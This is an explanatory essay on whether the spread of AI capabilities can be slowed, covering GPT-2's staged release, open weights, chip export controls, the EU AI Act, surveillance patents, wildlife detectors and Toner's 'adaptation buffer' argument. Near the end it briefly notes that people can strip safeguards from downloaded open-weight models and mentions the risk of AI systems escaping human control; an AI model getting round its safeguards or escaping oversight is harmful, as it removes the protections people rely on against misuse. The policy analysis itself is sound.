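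Clark also asked which companies would fill the gap. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. The large companies' decisions left police with fewer suppliers of facial recognition but didn't end its use, since police could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019, a year before Redmon's announcement, OpenAI made the best-documented attempt to slow a release. It described GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version with 124 million. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a delay of nine months.

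According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used the time to give four research organisations access to the larger models, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One studied how easily generated text fools people, another how extremists might use it, and the other two bias and detection. OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no working code for it, and the discussion had died down by mid-May.

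The lack of misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, in which case the delay prevented little. Solaiman and colleagues point out that they could not observe skilled groups such as government hackers. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions before the larger ones came out, but nobody can say how much harm that prevented.

OpenAI's control didn't last the full nine months. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling built their own version of the full model and published it after OpenAI's August release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, and collected web pages by following links that Reddit users had voted for. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it through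 a research programme. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most tests.

The students said they were publishing partly to show that the delay was pointless, since many others could do the same. But OpenAI's caution influenced some people. Grover's developers released their models in stages, the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its own models private, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also copied GPT-2, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. So one of the two student teams held back, but that wasn't enough, because a single release makes a model public.

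Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, accepted that secrecy would not work once they had described the model and released smaller versions. When Clark wrote about the inevitability of "certain kinds" of progress in 2020, he had recently helped to run an experiment in slowing it.

Even if no student had copied GPT-2 in 2019, falling costs would eventually have ended the delay, because a hobbyist could have copied it a few years later. By June 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20 (Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). That is a 2,500-fold drop from the students' $50,000 in just under five years, or about fivefold a year.

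A staged release can also fail within days. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, first let people use the model only on its own servers while it prepared to publish the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them 12 days later. According to the same paper, serious research on a model's social effects usually takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

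### Keeping the weights private

OpenAI went further with GPT-3 in 2020, selling access to the model but never releasing the weights. BLOOM, a free model of similar size, arrived about two years later, in July 2022. About a thousand researchers worked together to build it, using a French public supercomputer. By contrast, two students had matched GPT-2 in about six months. These are only two cases, but they fit the idea that withholding a model works for longer when the model is expensive to copy.

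Open models now catch up with closed ones within months, because several companies with large budgets choose to publish their models. They could stop, as OpenAI did before it returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. If only one stopped, the others would limit the effect. If every Chinese company had stopped publishing and Amazon had not, the lag might have roughly doubled, judging by Raschka's figures for December 2026. It would probably have kept growing, because developers of open models learn from each other's releases.

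Since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, a change of policy slows improvement but leaves existing capabilities where they are.

### Licences

Licences have had even less effect on the spread of detectors. Companies that don't want to publish their code under YOLO26's AGPL licence, or pay Ultralytics for an exemption, can use the Apache-licensed versions of RF-DETR. They can also use the original YOLOv4 code, which Roboflow says has no commercial restrictions.

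The AGPL may even speed up progress a little, because it makes some users share their improvements. A licence could instead forbid particular uses, such as weapons, but it would then not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, and it would be hard to enforce against an army or a criminal. Copyright protects code but not the method behind it, so another developer can write new code for the same method, as Jocher did with YOLOv3.

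### Chips and export rules

Controls on hardware have a better chance of slowing the development of large models, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. In October 2022, the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with a modified chip, the H800, which stayed within the rules by moving data between chips more slowly. The United States banned the H800 too in October 2023, but Chinese companies had already bought many. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

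Chinese companies went on to build most of the best open-weight models despite the controls. The controls may still have slowed them. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones, though nobody knows how long the lag would have been with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to find more efficient methods, which then spread through their published models.

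Chip controls have almost no effect on small detectors, because people around the world already own gaming cards that can train them. A strict limit on large data centres would probably slow progress on detectors only indirectly and after several years, by cutting off what developers reuse from larger models.

China proposed its own export controls in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would leave the main supply of leading open-weight models largely unaffected. But it also suggests that a few decisions might be enough to interrupt that supply, because one government has authority over most of the companies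 involved.

### Technologies that people have held back

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations. These are technologies that seemed valuable to someone and that people had the means to pursue, but avoided or greatly slowed. They include human cloning, nuclear power in many countries, and attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. These examples disprove the general rule that people always build what they can profit from, which the inevitability argument often relies on.

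The usual reply is that the restrained technologies were expensive, easy to see or made by only a few producers. A nuclear power station costs billions of dollars, takes years to build and needs a licence, so a government can block it at many points. Anyone spraying enough particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would be noticed. A person can train a detector at home without anyone's permission or knowledge.

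Gene splicing is harder to reconcile with this reply. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments, although many laboratories could soon have done them. Researchers largely respected the pause until they agreed on safety rules the next year. But most of them knew each other, depended on public funding and could expect the pause to be short, unlike the thousands of strangers who had copied Darknet.

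The reply therefore works well for detectors and less well for large language models. Training a leading model is expensive, and only a few companies do it. The large data centres it requires use a lot of power and are hard to hide, although outsiders can't tell what the chips are doing. In these respects, training such a model is closer to nuclear power than to YOLOv4, although demand for AI is probably stronger and rival governments have more reason to compete.

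### Limits on building and limits on using

A limit on development works best before anyone has published the capability, and it affects good and bad uses alike. If someone had suppressed YOLO in 2016, neither the army nor the people counting zebras could have used it. A limit on use can come later and be more selective, but someone has to detect and punish violations.

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds. Developers of general-purpose models must document their work, but those who release a model under a free licence are exempt from some requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A small detector isn't a general-purpose model, so these rules don't restrict its release.

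The Act's ban on certain uses is more relevant to detectors. Since February 2025, it has barred police in the EU from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other physical features, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also bans companies from building facial recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. A city can still use YOLO26 to count pedestrians, but the police can't freely connect the same cameras to a system that identifies them in real time.

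These rules protect privacy in some of the ways Redmon might have wanted, but they don't apply to systems used only for military purposes, which also worried him. They work best against organisations with budgets, procurement records and lawyers, such as police forces, which risk a court case if they break the rules. A stalker with a webcam and a free detector may never be caught.

For some capabilities, a limit on use would come too late. Hacking is already illegal, but that won't stop a criminal in another country from using an open-weight model to find a flaw in a browser. Delaying the release of the weights can help more, because it gives developers time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking, so developers already have some time, but it protects only people whose software is updated soon enough.

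## Where have cheap detectors and summarisers spread, and what responses follow?

People use cheap detectors to watch crowds, count jaguars and help drones track targets. Automatic summaries reach more than 2.5 billion people through Google's search engine. Getting a model is often easier than putting it to use, because users still have to label local examples, install cameras and deal with mistakes. For more dangerous capabilities, the best general response is to delay their spread and use the time to build defences. This will fail for harms that nobody can defend against in time, where the case for restricting access is much stronger.

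### From conference papers to surveillance patents

Some of the best evidence on surveillance comes from patents. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents citing them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

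In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The patents covered faces and limbs, everyday activities such as shopping, and places such as homes and offices. The wording often hid this, for example by calling people "objects". The COCO dataset also counts people among its 80 kinds of object, so a detector trained on it can find them without further training.

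These figures don't measure how much surveillance there is. Companies never build much of what they patent, and extracting data about people could include detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake. The conference also grew a great deal, so surveillance's share of the field may not have grown fivefold. But the sample is evidence against the idea that surveillance is a minor sideline, a point that Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, makes in Trinity College Dublin's announcement of the study. Birhane also suggests that researchers refuse such work and protest against it together, which would go further than Joseph Redmon's individual decision to leave computer vision research.

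Cities also use detectors to analyse traffic video, researchers use them to track pigs on farms, doctors use them to spot suspicious growths on scans, and the US Army has used Redmon's algorithms in drones. Such uses are hard to count, and these examples don't show how many cities, farms, clinics or military units rely on a detector. *Ultralytics YOLO26* calls the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but this is the developer's own claim and comes without a figure.

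### Jaguars and other wildlife

Wildlife biologists use camera traps, which take a picture when something moves, and large projects collect thousands or millions of images. Identifying the animals by hand could take decades, according to *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026). Software can process about a million images a day.

In 2025, Google released SpeciesNet, a tool that identifies animals in camera-trap images, as free open-source software. It covers nearly 2,500 categories of mammals, birds and reptiles, according to Google's *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*. In the Tahuamanu region of Peru, the conservation charity WWF and its partners have 136 camera traps in timber and conservation areas, and they use SpeciesNet on the images to help study how many jaguars live there.

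Nobody knows how many people use MegaDetector, a free program that finds animals, people and vehicles in camera-trap images. Its guide says "we don't know who's using it unless you contact us". Anyone counting the security cameras that run a free detector would face the same problem. A low count of known users is therefore weak evidence that a free detector has few users.

### Summaries inside search

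Most people now see automatic summaries in a search engine. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google's AI Overviews, which summarise web pages above the search results, reached more than 2.5 billion users. In July, Google's chief executive said that AI Mode, a more conversational kind of search, had passed one billion monthly users within about nine months of its worldwide expansion (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

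The figures measure reach better than demand, since many people see an AI Overview without asking for one. But the summaries don't seem to be driving people away from Google. Searches were growing faster in October than at any time in the previous five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's separate Gemini app had also reached one billion users, though people use it for many tasks besides summarising.

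In research, Semantic Scholar's automatic summaries covered nearly 60 million papers by 2023. In offices, summarising is harder to separate from other uses of AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that nearly 90% of the 100 largest US companies use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, but that figure doesn't measure how many employees at each company use it.

Outside developers and companies were sending about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in July. Summarising the ten million papers covered by Semantic Scholar's 2020 launch would take about 13 billion tokens, which is 36 seconds of traffic at that rate.

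The most widely used summarisers are free, but Google controls the models behind them. Most users can't run these models independently, change them or keep using an old version if Google replaces it. Google's small open-weight Gemma models, a free alternative, had passed 900 million downloads by July, although one developer or automated system can account for many downloads.

### When a free model isn't enough

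MegaDetector is fast and free, yet many conservation groups have struggled to use their camera-trap images, which pile up on hard drives. These groups lack someone who can run the software and turn its output into something useful. The MegaDetector team offers to process other people's backlogs.

Other developers have filled some of the gaps. EcoAssist lets people run MegaDetector on their own computers without writing code. WildTrax, an online service for managing camera-trap data, uses MegaDetector to remove empty pictures and has added a model that separates cattle from other animals. A general wildlife detector saves a lot of work, but identifying cattle still required training another model.

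Labelled data is often the main cost of such local work. A model may do badly on species that were rare in its training images, which are often the ones conservationists care about most. Some detectors can search for anything a user types in, but *Ultralytics YOLO26* notes that this works poorly for things that are hard to describe briefly, such as new industrial defects or very similar biological specimens. A factory looking for an unfamiliar kind of crack may still have to collect and label examples.

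Hardware also matters, because even when the model is free, someone has to pay for 136 cameras and for the people who maintain them in a rainforest. The chip can also limit the choice of model. YOLO models use standard operations that run on many kinds of device, while some transformer detectors need special ones that are harder to support. Ultralytics has a commercial reason to emphasise this difference, but it is a real problem for anyone who already owns the hardware.

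The consequences of mistakes vary even more. Suppose a project has a million images, of which 100 contain a jaguar. A model finds 90 of them and wrongly reports a jaguar in 0.1% of the other images, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. A biologist then has to check about 1,090 images, more than nine in ten of which contain no jaguar. That is still an excellent result, because the biologist can skip the other 99.9% of the images.

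The same numbers would be worrying in a hospital. The model would miss ten patients, and staff would get 11 false alarms for every real one and might start to ignore the alarms.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a commercial tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in tests by its developer, the medical records company Epic, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help as an early warning. A free object detector could fail for the same reason if its developers tested it on data that didn't match its real use.

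Legal limits can also stop an organisation from using a model that works well. The EU, for example, restricts police use of live facial recognition.

### Who has to wait

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly capabilities improve. They expect models to keep improving quickly and capable ones to remain widely available. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

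The article objects to two common reactions to such bottlenecks. Some people assume that very capable AI will remove them. Others treat them as permanent and don't ask whether people can test drugs faster without making the drugs less safe. The article launches a new research organisation and sets out its views, so it argues for its claims more than it tests them.

The argument applies better to detectors than to summaries. A hospital that adopts a detector may have to approve it, connect it to its records and retrain staff. Google could add AI Mode to a search engine that billions of people already used, and none of them had to buy equipment or get a manager's approval. If these summaries are changing how people do research or office work, that change is probably slower than the spread of the summaries themselves.

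These delays affect organisations more than individuals. A stalker who wants to watch one house doesn't need a procurement process, a safety review or a very accurate model. Slow organisations can therefore delay many of the benefits of a free detector while barely delaying its misuse by individuals. Mass surveillance, however, needs cameras, staff and a budget, and opponents can object to each of these.

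### Keeping capabilities from spreading

Some people want to prevent the most dangerous AI capabilities from spreading at all, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that an unusually clear version of this idea comes from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their plan is to track advanced chips, protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and build safeguards that stop models from helping attackers.

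The case for restrictions is that a future model might help a terrorist group attack a power grid or create a biological weapon, and one success could kill thousands or even millions of people. Toner accepts this but doubts that the restrictions could last.

Toner's main objection depends on the difference between limiting the most advanced models and limiting a fixed level of capability. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but the cost of matching any particular one keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train:

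| Years later | Cost if it falls 3.9-fold a year | Cost if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $6.6 million | $25 million |
| 4 | $430,000 | $6.3 million |
| 6 | $28,000 | $1.6 million |

The faster rate is close to most estimates for language models, and the slower one may be more realistic for small developers. At either rate, a rule that covered only $100 million training runs would soon miss cheaper models with the same capability. Regulators would have to monitor more and more people, eventually including some ordinary computer owners.

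Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Controls on nuclear weapons have been difficult even though bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They have required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on extraordinary government interventions.

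Leading AI models have a similar bottleneck in the thousands of chips needed to train them, at least at first. Toner thinks export controls could limit who builds the largest computing clusters, even though they are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy. That is true of detectors and of any model whose weights are public, but much less true of a new model that is very expensive to train and whose owner keeps the weights secure.

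A temporary restriction is therefore easier to defend than a permanent one. Toner supports keeping the most capable new models private for months or years before equivalents become freely available. She finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, say they want little more than this. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how long a restriction can last and how intrusive it would have to be.

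Even a well-enforced delay wouldn't cover every risk. According to an article in Lawfare, rules focused on releases can miss serious risks from the models companies use internally.

### Using the time before they spread

Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. A simple sum shows whether there is enough time:

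spare time = warning + lag − preparation

The warning is the time between people seeing the danger coming and the first capable model appearing. The lag is the time the capability then takes to spread, and the preparation is the time defenders need.

If the lag is six months, roughly the figure for hacking, and nobody has any warning, a software company that can fix its products in two months has four months to spare. A hospital that needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment would finish 30 months too late, so it would need at least 30 months' warning.

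Delaying the release of open-weight models lengthens the lag. Better forecasts give more warning, and Toner praises AI companies for trials that measure how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon. By 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

Defenders can also try to prepare faster. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define resilience as the capacity to adapt, and argue that work on it should accompany efforts to change what AI systems can do. Their framework covers three kinds of response, which *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* illustrates with scam emails tailored to each victim. For example, people could avoid the harmful use by deterring scammers, defend against the initial harm with better email filters, and remedy the damage by helping banks recover stolen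 money.

Toner gives similar examples for larger threats, but stresses that experts should choose the actual measures. Governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, and require companies that make DNA to screen orders. DNA screening can still help after the AI model has become free, because it restricts a physical step that an attacker might need.

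Better AI can help defenders too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the strongest models could use them to find software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. In July 2026, Google announced a small model that works with another of its tools to find and fix such flaws, and Pichai said it performed about as well as far larger models. That would make protection cheaper, but it also suggests that attackers may soon be able to find flaws with small models too.

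The International Center for Law & Economics expects the result to look more like ordinary cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nuclear non-proliferation. This seems right for threats that defenders can monitor and whose damage they can repair as they go, but it is less reassuring for an attack that could do enormous damage the first time it works.

The strongest objection to relying on adaptation is that some defences may never be ready in time. Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour attackers, so that even a better model would not be enough to protect people. A company might use AI to design a vaccine in days but would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The organisational delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe slow down defenders too.

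Toner admits that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. The buffer could disappear if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Several threats might also arrive at once. These are serious weaknesses, and Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work, but argues that it is a better bet than permanent restriction.

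The history of surveillance gives another reason to doubt that governments will act early, even when they have plenty of time. The EU's restrictions on live facial recognition took effect in February 2025, about nine years after the first YOLO detector, and researchers had been publishing relevant work for decades.

The best policy therefore depends on the harm. If defenders can be ready within a few months, a short delay may be enough. If they would need years and one attack could be catastrophic, governments have good reason to restrict the capability early and for as long as they can, even if the restriction will eventually fail. Pilz and colleagues similarly recommend watching for capabilities that favour attackers and preparing ways to limit their spread before those capabilities appear.

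### How far detectors are a guide

Detectors are unusually hard to restrict because they are cheap to build, have been public for years and have many harmless uses. Other AI capabilities may be easier to restrict.

Leading language models are so expensive to train that a few companies can limit access to a new capability, which no detector developer could do. That control weakens as training costs fall, and it may disappear much sooner if one of those companies publishes its model's weights.

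Developers usually publish the best real-time detectors straight away, which leaves hardly any time to adapt before they are widely available. Dangerous language-model capabilities will probably appear first at companies with very large computing budgets. Those companies can warn governments while few other people have access, provided they test for the dangers and share what they find.

The difference in usefulness is the least clear. Blocking detectors would hurt shops, farmers and people counting zebras, but very few people legitimately need help creating a dangerous pathogen. A company can refuse to give that help without losing many customers. Legitimate and malicious hacking are harder to separate, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Once a general model's weights are public, people can also remove its safeguards, so a model that someone downloads to summarise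 papers may give them access to its more dangerous abilities.

Detectors are therefore a reasonable guide to a capability that has been public for several years and has become cheap, but a much weaker guide to the first months after release, when restrictions and preparation can help most.

Cheap detectors and summarisers are a poor guide to the risk that AI systems might escape human control. A detector draws boxes around objects and cannot pursue a plan. Toner applies the case for adaptation only to the risk of people misusing AI, noting that societies have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.
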